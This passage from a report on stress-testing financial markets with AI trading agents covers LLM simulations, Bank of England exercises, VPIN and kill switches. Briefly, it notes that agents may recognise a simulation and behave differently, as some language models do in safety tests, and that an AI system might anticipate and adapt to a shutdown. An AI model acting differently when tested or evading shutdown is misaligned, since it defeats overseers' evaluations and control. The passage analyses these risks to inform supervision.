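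Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human behaviour. In 15 of them, the only evidence of realism was a judgement, sometimes made by another language model, that the simulation looked right. About half the studies compared results with data from real people, which is an improvement on many older simulations, but they often compared the wrong thing. For example, checking that agents' posts read like human posts reveals little about how an algorithm changes behaviour on social media. Similarly, an LLM investor could write convincingly about its worries and still withdraw its money far more readily than people do, so its withdrawals should be compared with records of when real investors withdrew.

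One of the studies, by Yang and colleagues, found that an early like or dislike on a Reddit comment led others to follow, and that the effect was stronger among LLM agents than among people. This difference is an error if the agents stand in for human investors, because it would make investor runs too common in the simulation, but it is a finding if the question is how AI agents herd. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of variety in behaviour among the concerns about LLM agents. That lack likewise makes them poor substitutes for a crowd of people, but a supervisor who expects a crowd of AI traders needs to measure it.

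LLMs may also behave erratically in situations very unlike their training data, which Larooij and Törnberg consider a particular problem for simulating unprecedented events. Erratic behavior makes an LLM useless as a stand-in for a human in such a simulation, but it is informative when the LLM is a copy of a real trading agent, since the real agent might be just as erratic in a crisis.

When LLMs in a simulation represent AI systems rather than people, the tester doesn't need human data but does need to use the same model, instructions, tools and limits as firms do. A change in wording alone can alter the result, as it did in *Ex Machina*. When LLMs stand in for people, no single wording is correct, so the tester should try several and report the range of results. Simulations that combine the two, such as AI fund managers with human clients, need both human data and evidence that the AI agents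 match those firms use.

### Agents that have read about the episode

LLM agents, unlike rule-based ones, may recognise the historical event being replayed. Their training data probably includes accounts of the crash of 6 May 2010 and of how prices recovered within half an hour. An agent that recognises the day may buy during the fall because it can predict the recovery. The replay would then look calmer than a real crash, and the tester could mistake this for evidence that AI traders stabilise markets. Wang and Saxena saw this kind of effect with the false report about President Obama, when Gemini sold much more often after they removed his name.

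Contamination can also make a simulation look better than it is. Larooij and Törnberg point out that models are trained on the scientific literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may be reproduced from earlier studies. Agreement with those studies is then weak evidence that the simulation is valid. The same doubt applies to the investors in *Ex Machina* that recognised their situation as a textbook problem.

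A tester can run a past episode twice, once as it happened and once with different names, dates and price levels. If the agents behave differently, their recognition of the episode is affecting the result. Hua and colleagues made a similar comparison when they simulated the world wars with LLMs as countries, running the simulation with and without the countries' identities hidden. The disguise is imperfect, because an unusual sequence of prices may be recognisable without its date. A model is less likely to recognise episodes that happened after its training data end, but there are few of them, and the next model's training data may include them.

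Models also change faster than research on them is published. Larooij and Törnberg submitted their review in April 2025 and the journal published it in November. A simulation study on the same timetable could describe a model that trading firms had already replaced. Keeping a copy of the old model lets others repeat the study, but a supervisor also needs to know whether the result holds for the new one. The practical solution is to rerun the simulation on each new version. If the results barely change over several versions, the tester has some reason to expect similar results from the next.

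Rerunning costs money. Larooij and Törnberg price a simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls at $5 per run for a cheap model in June 2025. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. A more capable model would cost $100 per run and therefore $100,000 in all. (They say half a million, but their own prices give the lower figure.)

These costs may explain why most of the reviewed studies relied on a single run. If a failure happens in 30% of runs, one run misses it 70% of the time. Even ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

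### Three grades of claim

How much evidence a simulation needs depends on what the tester claims. The weakest claim is that a failure is possible, a stronger one is that it happens under particular conditions, and the strongest is that it has a particular probability.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This failure is possible | At least one run that ends in failure, in which every step is something the real participants could do |
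| It happens under these conditions | Many runs across the uncertain settings, parts checked with data from stressed markets, and agreement between independent models |
| It has this probability | All of the above, plus how often the conditions occur and reason to think that no important route to failure is missing |

A simulation can show that a failure is possible without matching any past event, provided it gets the steps leading to the failure right. The tester should therefore check that the result does not depend on an artefact of the simulator, as with failures found by automated search. With AI agents, the tester can also run the agents that firms actually use, so that at least their responses are real.

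The jump between 2.9 and 3 points per sale matters for conditional claims. A tester who knows that the boundary lies there, but not on which side the real market falls, can make the honest and useful claim that "a crash follows if sales move the price by 3 points or more". It would be a mistake to drop the condition because sales appear to move the price by only 2 points in calm markets.

Probabilities are much harder to estimate. Suppose that between 10% and 60% of simulated markets crash after a certain shock, depending on the assumptions, and that the shock happens somewhere between once in 10 years and once in 40. The yearly probability of a crash from this cause is then between 0.25% and 6%, a 24-fold range that doesn't account for causes the simulation leaves out. Running more simulations would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about the assumptions and the frequency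 of shocks.

Showing that a failure is possible is enough to justify a safeguard that does little harm and is easy to remove, such as a limit on how fast one program may sell. The Chicago exchange did not need to know how likely a failure was to build the safeguard that paused trading in May 2010. The tester should still simulate the market with the safeguard in place, in case participants adapt to it. A safeguard that can do serious harm, such as a switch that stops trading across a whole market, needs the second grade of evidence. The switch does harm whenever it goes off by mistake, and nobody can choose a sensible trigger without knowing the conditions under which a crash develops.

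A supervisor needs at least a rough probability of a failure to decide whether a capital charge, which obliges a firm to hold extra capital against a risk, is worth its cost. The charge must be a definite size, it applies every day, and it may reduce lending. A probability estimate ranging from 0.25% to 6% could support almost any charge, including none. The Federal Reserve avoids needing a probability by basing a bank's buffer on its losses in a chosen recession. A supervisor could do the same with a simulated crash among AI traders, but the charge would then depend on the choice of scenario, and the simulation would still have to get each firm's loss right. American banks have already sued over the existing test, and they would have a stronger case against a charge based on a simulation of a crash that had never happened.

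## Exercises in which firms play their own responses

A supervisor who doubts that simulated traders behave like real ones can ask real firms what they would do. The Bank of England did so in its first system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES). It launched the exercise in June 2023, began the first round that November and published the final report a year later (Bank of England, *System-wide exploratory scenario*, 2025). The exercise covered the markets for gilts (British government bonds), sterling corporate bonds, related derivatives and repo. In a repo, a firm sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later for slightly more, which amounts to a loan secured on the bond.

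### Two rounds with about 50 firms

The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. According to the Bank of England, they did over 60% of gilt trading in 2023, and the banks among them did about 74% of banks' gilt repo business. They also covered more than 90% of the market for liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use for hedging and which nearly collapsed in 2022. Staff also interviewed about 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and non-bank trading firms.

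In the first round, each fund, insurer and pension scheme worked out its losses and cash needs for each of the scenario's ten days and explained what it would do. Banks reported how much they would lend to these clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. All the firms estimated how much collateral they would pay to or receive from the others. Staff could then compare the answers to check, for instance, whether banks would make the loans that funds were counting on.

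In the second round, staff told participants where their expectations conflicted. The updated scenario also had a bigger fall in corporate bond prices and a shortage of repo loans and hedging contracts. Participants then said whether they would act differently.

The European Central Bank's 2026 reverse test could not have included a round like this, because each bank designed its own crisis, leaving no common event in which to compare their plans.

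### Loans that funds expected and banks would refuse

The scenario's rise in interest rates forced many firms to hand over more collateral on their derivatives and loans. These demands for collateral, known as *margin calls*, came to about £94 billion for firms other than banks. The firms met most of them with bonds they already owned, but some planned to borrow if needed.

More than half of the participating fund managers counted on extra repo loans for at least some urgent cash needs. The banks' answers suggest that over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks would have renewed nearly all their existing repo loans, but would have lent more to fewer than 20% of the participating clients.

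The Bank of England found that the banks had enough money to lend but held back, mainly because a hedge fund had defaulted in the scenario and they worried about which client might be next. Their caution was prudent, and it is also reasonable for a fund to plan to borrow against good bonds. For example, a fund that faces a margin call of 10 and has 4 in cash might plan to borrow 6 against its gilts. The fund survives its own stress test, and the bank survives its own, in which it makes no new loans. But when both act as planned, the fund has to sell gilts worth 6 in a falling market.

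The mismatch did little direct harm in the exercise because few funds needed new loans and most had cash to fall back on. The Bank worried more about how funds might react to the surprise, such as by selling assets as a precaution. Investors might also be unable to borrow to buy cheap gilts, which would remove buyers when they were needed. This finding is fairly credible even though self-reported behaviour is often unreliable, since banks have no obvious reason to exaggerate their unwillingness to help clients.

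### How safer pension funds put pressure on corporate bonds

The most serious problem came from a chain of reasonable decisions:

1. Gilt yields rose, and LDI funds used up much of their buffers to meet margin calls.
2. The LDI funds asked pension schemes for about £16.5 billion to rebuild the buffers.
3. Pension schemes raised much of this by withdrawing money from corporate bond funds and other funds, or by selling assets directly. In most cases, managers followed instructions agreed in advance, which took no account of the price.
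4. The corporate bond funds sold bonds to pay the pension schemes.

Pension schemes, funds, insurers and banks wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of the safer type of sterling corporate bond (the sum of the Bank of England's rounded figures). Banks were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their own books, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. About £1 billion of these bonds was traded on a typical day in 2023. Other investors would eventually buy at lower prices, but more slowly than the sellers sold. The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity", in which prices have to fall rapidly before enough buyers appear.

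A test of any one firm would have missed this, because the pension scheme meets its call, the LDI fund gets its money and the bank stays within its limits. Part of the pressure even came from a successful reform, as the LDI funds were rushing to rebuild the bigger buffers they have held since the 2022 crisis.

The gilt market held up. Firms other than banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, whereas LDI and pension funds had sold about £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. But the £4.7 billion used up 70% of the gilts banks were willing to take on before they would want a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. The Bank estimated that by October 2024, when hedge funds were borrowing heavily against gilts, a similar shock combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to them could have caused up to £5 billion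 of extra sales.

This mechanism has since had a mild test in real markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November, says that hedge funds cutting their borrowing appear to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. The effect on gilts was limited, and the gilt and gilt repo markets worked well. The French episode suggests that the mechanism is real, but it doesn't show how British markets would cope with a shock as large as the one in the exercise.

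### How far two rounds can follow a chain reaction

The Bank of England found no evidence that the expected fall in corporate bond prices would lead to significant further sales, which could have started a feedback loop. Two rounds may not be enough to reveal such a loop, depending on how it develops. Suppose the ten portfolio managers take part in an exercise with a 5% shock. In each round, the organiser announces how far the price has fallen, each manager says whether it would sell, and the organiser adds 2 percentage points to the fall for each sale.

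| Managers' thresholds | Fall after round 1 | Fall after round 2 | Fall if rounds continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Three points apart, from 5% to 32% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Two points apart, from 5% to 23% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

One round is enough when all the managers react to the same shock, as in simple herding. Two rounds are too few when each sale sets off just one more. With thresholds two points apart, the exercise needs ten rounds to reach 25%. If it stops earlier, the organiser still gets a warning, because a new manager is selling in the last round. In the SWES, firms faced worse bond prices in the second round and reported no significant extra sales. That is reasonable evidence against a chain reaction at those prices, though a larger fall could have started one.

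An organiser could avoid the problem by asking each manager the price at which it would sell, then calculating all the later rounds without further meetings. This works only if managers know those prices.

### A second exercise, with AI in the background

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second SWES on private markets, where investors lend to companies or buy them without using a public exchange. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) reported in June that 46 firms were taking part voluntarily. The scenario is a five-year global recession in which British output falls by 4% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. After the first round, firms receive a summary of what the others did and can revise their answers.

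In this Bank of England scenario, fears of disruption from AI lower the value of software companies, while high energy prices and a shortage of components slow the development of new models. Shares in British technology companies fall by 50% over two years, compared with 35% for the market as a whole. The scenario can show how lenders respond to a collapse in technology shares, but it does not include AI systems reacting to one another.

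The scenario also sets in advance some of the behaviour that the exercise is supposed to reveal. In the second year, for example, many financial firms look for ways to supply money to struggling companies, which helps to dampen the stress. The Bank asks participants under what conditions they would provide such support, but a firm that reads that others are stabilising the market has less reason to pull back, so its answer may be calmer than its real reaction.

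Lyon (2026), in *Private credit firms draft in City advisers*, reported that the Bank had allowed participants to bring in external advisers, which may help smaller firms work through the scenario's roughly 200 economic and financial variables. However, an adviser may describe a sensible response rather than what the firm would do under pressure, and firms that share an adviser may give more similar answers than they otherwise would.

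By mid-November the first round was almost over. *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (tradingcenter.it, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, reported that the Bank was close to publishing interim findings. Nathanaël Benjamin, a senior Bank official, had said on 18 November that the next phase would examine whether collective reactions could amplify a shock. The final report is due in 2027.

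### Parliament's request for an AI stress test

The Treasury Committee of the House of Commons recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms and markets, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate AI test.

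She listed three kinds of work instead. The Bank was analysing a range of economic outcomes from AI investment, so that its broader stress tests, including system-wide ones, would cover them. It was adding AI scenarios to tests of cyber security and operations. It was also working with other countries' authorities on simulations of herding by AI trading agents, the subject of Project Logos. Only the simulations directly concern failures that arise from interactions between AI systems.

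Breeden wrote that financial firms had apparently not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. This is a fair reason not to hold an exercise immediately, since firms that barely use trading agents have little to report about them. But the first SWES took about 17 months from launch to final report, so if the Bank waits until agents are common, the market may have changed by the time it publishes its first findings.

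The Bank may not wait that long. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, October 2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reported that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next SWES, though one unnamed source said nobody had made a decision. The story lists worries about AI including herding by trading agents, weak cyber defences and a collapse in AI share prices. Each would need a different exercise, and a scenario about share prices could again leave out the agents.

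### Exercises about cyberattacks and outages

The Bank has firmer plans for operational tests, which examine whether firms can keep services such as payments running. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models and will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services. In December 2026 the authorities were due to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. An industry-wide simulation in October had examined an outage at a global cloud computing provider.

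The Bank emphasises recovery because it has doubts about prevention. In Bangkok in October, Breeden said that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026), she wants them to have "bare metal" recovery options for their core services that are independent of their main computer systems.

Reactions to a cloud outage or a cyberattack on one bank can cause an interaction failure, even though the outage or attack is not one itself. Suppose ten banks exchange payments directly, which makes 45 connections, and attackers take over one bank. If the other nine know which bank it is, they cut its nine connections and keep the other 36. If they don't know, and each disconnects from everyone to protect itself, no payments get through. In a test of one bank, disconnecting would count as a success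 because it keeps the attackers out. An exercise with all ten would show that they need a quick way to identify the affected bank.

This method suits operational tests better than market tests in one respect. People usually make the decision to disconnect a bank or restore a service, and they can say in advance what would persuade them. Trading decisions that an AI system makes by itself are harder to describe.

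### What staff can report about their AI systems

The first SWES gives some idea of how well firms can predict automated behaviour. They usually predicted each other correctly when the rules were simple and known to everybody, such as how much collateral a price change requires. They did much worse with *initial margin*, the collateral that clearing houses collect in case a firm defaults, which they calculate with computer models. According to the Bank of England, the median estimate by the firms that pay it was nine times what the clearing houses expected to collect.

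The firms had assumed that initial margin would rise about as much as in recent crises. But the clearing houses' models now included data from those crises, so they raised margin much less in response to a similar shock. Staff who predict a learning agent's behaviour from its past decisions could make the same mistake. The firms overestimated margin, which is the safer error, but the Bank warns that relying on past crises could also lead firms to underestimate it. A firm does know more about its own agent than about a clearing house's model, but if the agent is built on a language model, the firm may know only its instructions and limits, not what it will decide.

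An exercise can still usefully ask firms at what point a person would switch off their AI system. Suppose 50 firms each run a trading agent, and 40 of them say that a manager would switch it off after the market falls by 3%. Each firm has a sensible safeguard, but together they would remove 40 potential buyers at the same moment. The organiser can find this out without knowing how any of the agents trades, because people set the limits and can report them accurately.

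Speed is harder to capture, because firms in the first SWES reported what they would do day by day, whereas the futures crash of 6 May 2010 was over in about half an hour. AI agents could start and finish a chain reaction between two of the scenario's daily prices, and staff filling in a form would have no way of knowing. An organiser could divide a scenario day into minutes, but people cannot say what a fast program would do in each minute unless they run it.

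Leaving firms out can also distort the results. The first SWES leaned towards large firms. Non-bank trading firms, which include many of the fastest automated traders, gave interviews but did not take part. Scaling up the participants' answers may not correct for this, even with adjustments based on other data. Suppose participants do 60% of the trading and sell 6 units in a crisis. Simple scaling gives total sales of 10 units. If the missing firms mostly rely on one AI model and sell twice as much relative to their size, the true total is 14. Adding those firms or the model's developer to the exercise would help more than asking the same large firms for greater detail.

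### Connecting the agents themselves

Letting firms' own AI agents take part could address several of these problems. Firms could keep the agents on their own computers while the organiser runs a simulated market. The organiser would send the agents prices and news, match the orders they return, and repeat for as many rounds as necessary. Danielsson and Uthemann make a similar proposal, in which an authority's AI system would query firms' AI systems. None of the Bank's exercises described here connects firms' agents in this way. Project Logos uses agents in a simulated market, but not ones that firms have deployed.

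Such an exercise looks technically manageable. TradingAgents, the published trading system that Wang and Saxena timed, took more than four minutes per decision. If 50 such agents each decided every four minutes during ten eight-hour trading days, they would make 60,000 decisions. Each run would take at least 80 hours, even if all the agents worked at the same time. An organiser could complete a few dozen runs, but not the thousands that an automated search for the worst case might need.

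Other obstacles are more serious:

- The organiser would have to invent much more of the market. About 40 daily variables and a written story were enough for human participants. A trading agent may need prices by the second, a list of waiting orders and believable news.
- An agent might recognise the simulation and behave differently, as some language models do in safety tests.
- Firms might fear that their orders would reveal their trading strategies, even to a supervisor that keeps them confidential.
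- The organiser would have to make sure that agents could neither place real orders nor communicate outside the simulated market. The Bank's November report says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

A more modest version would avoid some of these problems. Each firm would run its agent privately on the scenario and report both what its staff expected the agent to do and what it did. If 50 firms took part, and their staff expected ten of the agents to sell but 30 did, the organiser would learn that many firms had failed to predict their own agents' behaviour. That would be useful even if the scenario were unrealistic.

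The organiser could also add up the agents' sales, lower the price and send back the new scenario within hours. It would then be practical to run ten rounds, which are enough to reveal the 25% fall that does not show up in two rounds when the managers' thresholds are two points apart. The exercise would not capture a race between agents that takes seconds, because the agents would be responding to prices that the organiser announced in steps.

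## Monitoring and early-warning indicators

Even an exercise that connected firms' own AI agents would start from an invented event. A supervisor who monitors the real market can observe real events involving the agents that firms actually use, with their real links to one another, and there is no test for them to recognise. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) argue in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* that regulators of fast markets have to anticipate breakdowns, and they offer an indicator for doing so.

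Monitoring can do three different jobs:

- *Measuring vulnerability* means estimating how much damage a shock would do if one came. For the ten portfolio managers, a supervisor could count how many have thresholds near 5%.
- *Signalling an imminent failure* means warning that a crash is likely within hours or days, for instance because the price is already down 4%.
- *Triggering a halt* means stopping trading automatically, say once the price has fallen by 8%.

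Mistakes do more harm when the response is more drastic. A supervisor who overestimates vulnerability may ask firms some needless questions, but a faulty trigger closes a working market.

### VPIN and the crash of May 2010

Easley and colleagues' indicator is the *volume-synchronized probability of informed trading*, or VPIN. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. If most orders are on one side of the market, the people sending them may know something, and market makers may protect themselves by withdrawing. VPIN measures how one-sided recent trading has been:

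1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume. For futures on the S&P 500 share index, a bucket holds one fiftieth of an average day's volume, or about 40,000 contracts.
2. Estimate how many contracts in each bucket came from eager buyers and how many from eager sellers.
3. Take the difference between the two, ignoring its sign.
4. Add up the differences for the last 50 buckets and divide by the total volume.

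If *V* is the size of a bucket, *n* the number of buckets, and *B* and *S* the bought and sold volume in each, then

VPIN = (the sum over the last *n* buckets of |*S* − *B*|) / (*nV*).

If three buckets of 1,000 contracts have 600, 700 and 500 bought, the differences between contracts bought and sold are 200, 400 and 0, so VPIN is 600/3,000, or 0.2. VPIN ranges from 0, when trading is balanced in every bucket, to 1, when it is entirely one-sided.

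Splitting the volume into buying and selling is the hard part, because trading records don't reliably show which side was eager to trade. Easley and colleagues first treated all the trades in a minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. In their 2012 version, the split depends on the size of the price change. A minute with no change counts as half buying and half selling, while a rise of one standard deviation counts as 84% buying.

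With this method, they found that VPIN had reached an extreme level, higher than 90% of readings, at least two hours before the crash of 6 May 2010. They suggested that regulators could use VPIN to slow or halt trading before a crash, and disclosed that they had a financial interest in it and had applied for a patent. In an earlier paper, they made the stronger claim that VPIN was at its highest level in the contract's history just before the crash began.

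Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt VPIN from trading records that began in January 2008. The original version rose from below 0.40 in early trading on the day of the crash to about 0.53 just before it. But it had been above 0.53 on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and it reached its record high only after the crash was over. The newer version had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

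They also found that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if buying and selling are no less balanced than before. In one of their examples, the same sequence of trades fills a bucket of 1,000 contracts at different speeds, and the original method sorts them minute by minute:

| Speed of trading | Minutes of data in the bucket | Measured imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 0.40 |
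| Three times | 2 | 0 |
| Four times | 2 | 0.60 |
| Five times | 2 | 0.80 |
| Six times | 1 | 1.00 |

When trading is fastest, one minute of trades fills a whole VPIN bucket, so the method counts every trade in the bucket as buying or every trade as selling. This happened between about 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, which explains why VPIN soared after the crash had begun. Andersen and Bondarenko replaced the one-minute intervals with blocks of equal volume to remove the effect of trading speed. After this change, high VPIN readings were associated with lower volatility, the opposite of what a warning indicator should show.

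The newer version does predict volatility to some extent, partly because its formula includes the size of recent price changes. It accounted for 39% of the variation in volatility over the next 50 buckets, compared with 34% for trading volume alone and 78% for the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices. A supervisor trying to anticipate a turbulent day would have done better to watch the VIX, although it gave no clear warning of the flash crash either.

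In *VPIN and the Flash Crash: A rejoinder* (2014), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate, and that independent research supported VPIN. Some of that research came from computer scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Wu, Bethel and colleagues write in *Testing VPIN on Big Data* that the laboratory's scientists began testing VPIN at the suggestion of a commissioner at the CFTC, the American futures regulator. In *A big data approach to analyzing market volatility* (2013), Wu, Bethel and colleagues tried 16,000 combinations of settings and raised the accuracy of VPIN's predictions from 80% to 93%.

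That figure is based on price movements, not crashes. *Sensitivity Analysis of the VPIN Metric*, a set of slides from the same laboratory, counts an alarm as correct if prices then move more than in a random period of the same length. The settings that score best out of 16,000 are also likely to do worse on new data.

*Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2018) found that high VPIN readings rarely signalled an unusual shortage of buyers and sellers, and only very occasionally came before price changes large enough to halt trading. VPIN was therefore a poor basis for halting a market. Regulators were at one point considering it for that purpose, according to Imperial College London's abstract of a talk by Andersen.

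### Why most alarms are false

Rare events make trouble even for a much better indicator. Suppose that one trading day in a thousand has a crash, and that an indicator gives a warning on 90% of crash days but also on 5% of ordinary days. In 10,000 days:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crash days (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Ordinary days (9,990) | about 500 | about 9,490 |

Only 9 of about 509 alarms, or 1.8%, are right. With 250 trading days a year, the supervisor would receive about 13 alarms annually, and one would be right every four or five years. For half the alarms to be right, the indicator could give false alarms on no more than about one in 1,100 ordinary days.

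The indicator can still be useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a crash that day from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 when a crash comes, it saves 1.8 on average each time the alarm sounds, which is more than it costs. Checking that staff are at their desks or asking large sellers to slow down might meet this test. A precaution that costs 5, such as closing the market for an hour, would not be worthwhile.

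VPIN looks similar when judged this way. An alarm set at its level just before the crash would have sounded on 26 earlier days as well as on 6 May, so one alarm in 27 would have been right, or one in 50 for the newer version. Some of those earlier days may have warranted an alarm, since the newer version was high throughout the financial crisis. But nobody could have known before 6 May which level to choose.

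It is also hard to measure how reliably an indicator detects rare crashes. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, it would have to catch 29 in a row. At one crash per thousand trading days, that would take about 116 years. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because there are plenty of ordinary days.

Traders may also respond to the indicator. Andersen and Bondarenko note that a few trades at the end of a minute or bucket can change VPIN, so if a halt depended on it, a trader could use such trades to cause or avoid one.

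### Slowing down before a tipping point

A different kind of indicator comes from the study of lakes, climates and other systems that can change suddenly. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Nature* that many such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called *critical slowing down*. This indicator is attractive because an observer may be able to detect it without a detailed model of the system.

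In the simplest version, a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains after one day, and new random disturbances arrive daily:

tomorrow's deviation = *a* × today's deviation + new disturbance.

As *a* approaches 1, the system takes longer to return to normal. Each day's deviation becomes more like the previous day's, and the deviations grow because the effects of old disturbances add to those of new ones. The variance of the deviations, a measure of their typical size, is 1/(1 − *a*²) times the variance of the daily disturbances.

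| Share left after a day (*a*) | Days for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, as a multiple of the daily disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for critical slowing down in three American and two European share indices before major crashes of the past century. They did not find it, though prices did become more variable before the crashes. They concluded that larger random shocks had probably pushed the markets past a tipping point that was still some way off, rather than the markets drifting towards it. They proposed rising variability as a warning sign but cautioned that it could give false alarms.

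The ten managers with identical 5% thresholds show how this can happen. No manager sells after a 4% fall, so the market responds to small shocks the same way the day before a crash as it did a year earlier, with no slowing to detect. But if the standard deviation of daily news rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of a fall of 5% or more on a given day goes from about one in 3.5 million to one in 160. A supervisor who watched variability would have reason to worry, though not about the managers in particular.

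AI could weaken even this signal if, as Danielsson and Uthemann expect, it makes markets calmer from day to day but extreme events more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) find that as more traders in a simulated market used similar AI signals, ordinary volatility barely changed but losses in the worst periods grew. In such a market, low variability would not mean that the risk of extreme losses was low.

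### Indicators for AI

Supervisors can measure vulnerability without knowing when a crash will come, which makes it a more promising target for monitoring. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, reported on how authorities can monitor financial firms' adoption of AI and the resulting vulnerabilities, such as dependence on a few suppliers. According to a footnote in Breeden's June 2026 speech, the Board began consulting that month on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Adoption figures are a sensible start, but they do not show whether firms' systems would act alike, so two markets where 70% of firms use AI could behave quite differently in a crisis.

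Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, suggests that supervisors keep a dashboard of which models firms use, where they run and for what purpose, along with major updates and reported incidents. The dashboard would also track signs that firms depend on the same suppliers or are changing their risks and cash holdings at the same time. Firms could enter the information on models, updates and incidents in a register. A supervisor could then see, for example, that 30 firms had just received the same model update, which would be a good time to repeat a simulation.

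Meng and Chen go further and propose a single number, the *AI Monoculture Index*:

AMI = φ × ρ × β.

Here φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is how closely their signals agree, and β is how strongly AI predictions change the values they predict. For instance, a prediction that a company will do badly may lower its share price and make it harder for the company to raise money, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

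| Quantity | Estimate | How Meng and Chen estimate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.70 | Growing similarity of American investment managers' reported holdings | Holdings can grow alike for reasons other than AI |
| ρ | 0.60 | Returns vary 36% less among AI users than among other managers | Assumes that the two groups' signals are otherwise equally noisy |
| β | 0.28 | How long gaps between share prices and estimated values last | Also reflects ordinary learning by investors |

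These figures give an index of about 0.12. In the model, AI amplifies extreme losses by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the index divided by the effect of trades on prices. Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. An index of 0.12 is compatible with both ends of that range, so a supervisor would also need to measure how far trades move prices. Danielsson points out that data on the price effect of large trades are missing.

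The holdings come from quarterly reports, so they cannot show herding within a day, as Meng and Chen acknowledge. Agents that trade differently in calm markets may still sell together in a crash. The spread of returns among AI users was about the same in calm and stressed periods, which is some evidence against this, but Meng and Chen's data cover few crises.

A larger problem is that the three quantities are multiplied, so the index is zero if any of them is zero. The ten managers do not predict anything, and their selling does not change the asset's underlying value, so β is zero. The index would therefore be zero even though a 5% shock to this group ends in a 25% fall. Meng and Chen built the index to track failures caused by self-reinforcing predictions, and a supervisor who used it as a general measure of AI risk would miss simple forced selling.

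### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A *circuit breaker* halts trading when prices move too far. It reacts to a fall that has already begun, so it mostly avoids the problem of false alarms, though it may interrupt a fall that bad news justifies. It also acts late. VPIN's inventors wanted to halt trading before the fall, which would prevent more damage if the warning were right.

Halting trading in one share can shift problems to others. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* documents how American single-share halts affected related shares that kept trading. If traders hold one share and have bet against another, a halt in either one stops them from adjusting that position, so they may have to trade the share that is still open.

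Breeden has raised market-wide kill switches as a possible safeguard against faulty AI models. She argues that supervisors cannot rely on each firm using its models well and must also be able to observe and contain what the models do together. She also thinks it unrealistic to have a person check every action an agent takes. An advantage of a market-wide switch is that it works even if nobody has identified the faulty model.

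Danielsson objects that authorities can suspend trading but cannot simply turn AI systems off. Firms may depend on them to function, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents, especially when AI systems at many institutions are connected. He adds that an AI system might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it, as portfolio managers might adapt to a trading halt.

Whether his objection is decisive depends on what the switch stops. If it stops all trading, nobody can sell at a collapsing price, but funds that need cash for a margin call cannot raise it either. If it stops only the AI agents, the market stays open but loses their buy orders. Suppose those were 70% of the waiting buy orders. If the effect of a sale is inversely proportional to the buy orders that remain, a sale that used to lower the price by 2% now lowers it by 6.7%. Suppose also that ten human managers have selling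 thresholds staggered from 5% to 32%. After a 5% shock, all ten would now sell, whereas only one would have sold with the AI agents' orders in place.

Meng and Chen found a similar effect when they slowed trading in their simulation. Fast AI traders withdrew, slower traders could not fill the gap, and the worst outcomes became worse than with no intervention. This result comes from one model, but it is a good reason to simulate a switch before building it.

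A switch that blocked only new sell orders from AI agents would leave their buy orders in place, but it would trap funds that have to sell to raise cash. The case for switching agents off is even weaker outside trading. If an agent runs a bank's payments, turning it off stops the payments unless staff can take over, so the bank needs a tested way to make payments without it.

### Choosing what to watch

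A computer can monitor every available indicator and flag anything unusual, but someone still needs an idea of how a failure might unfold to decide which alarms matter. For example, if a supervisor follows 1,000 independent indicators, and each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, there will be at least one false alarm on 63% of days.

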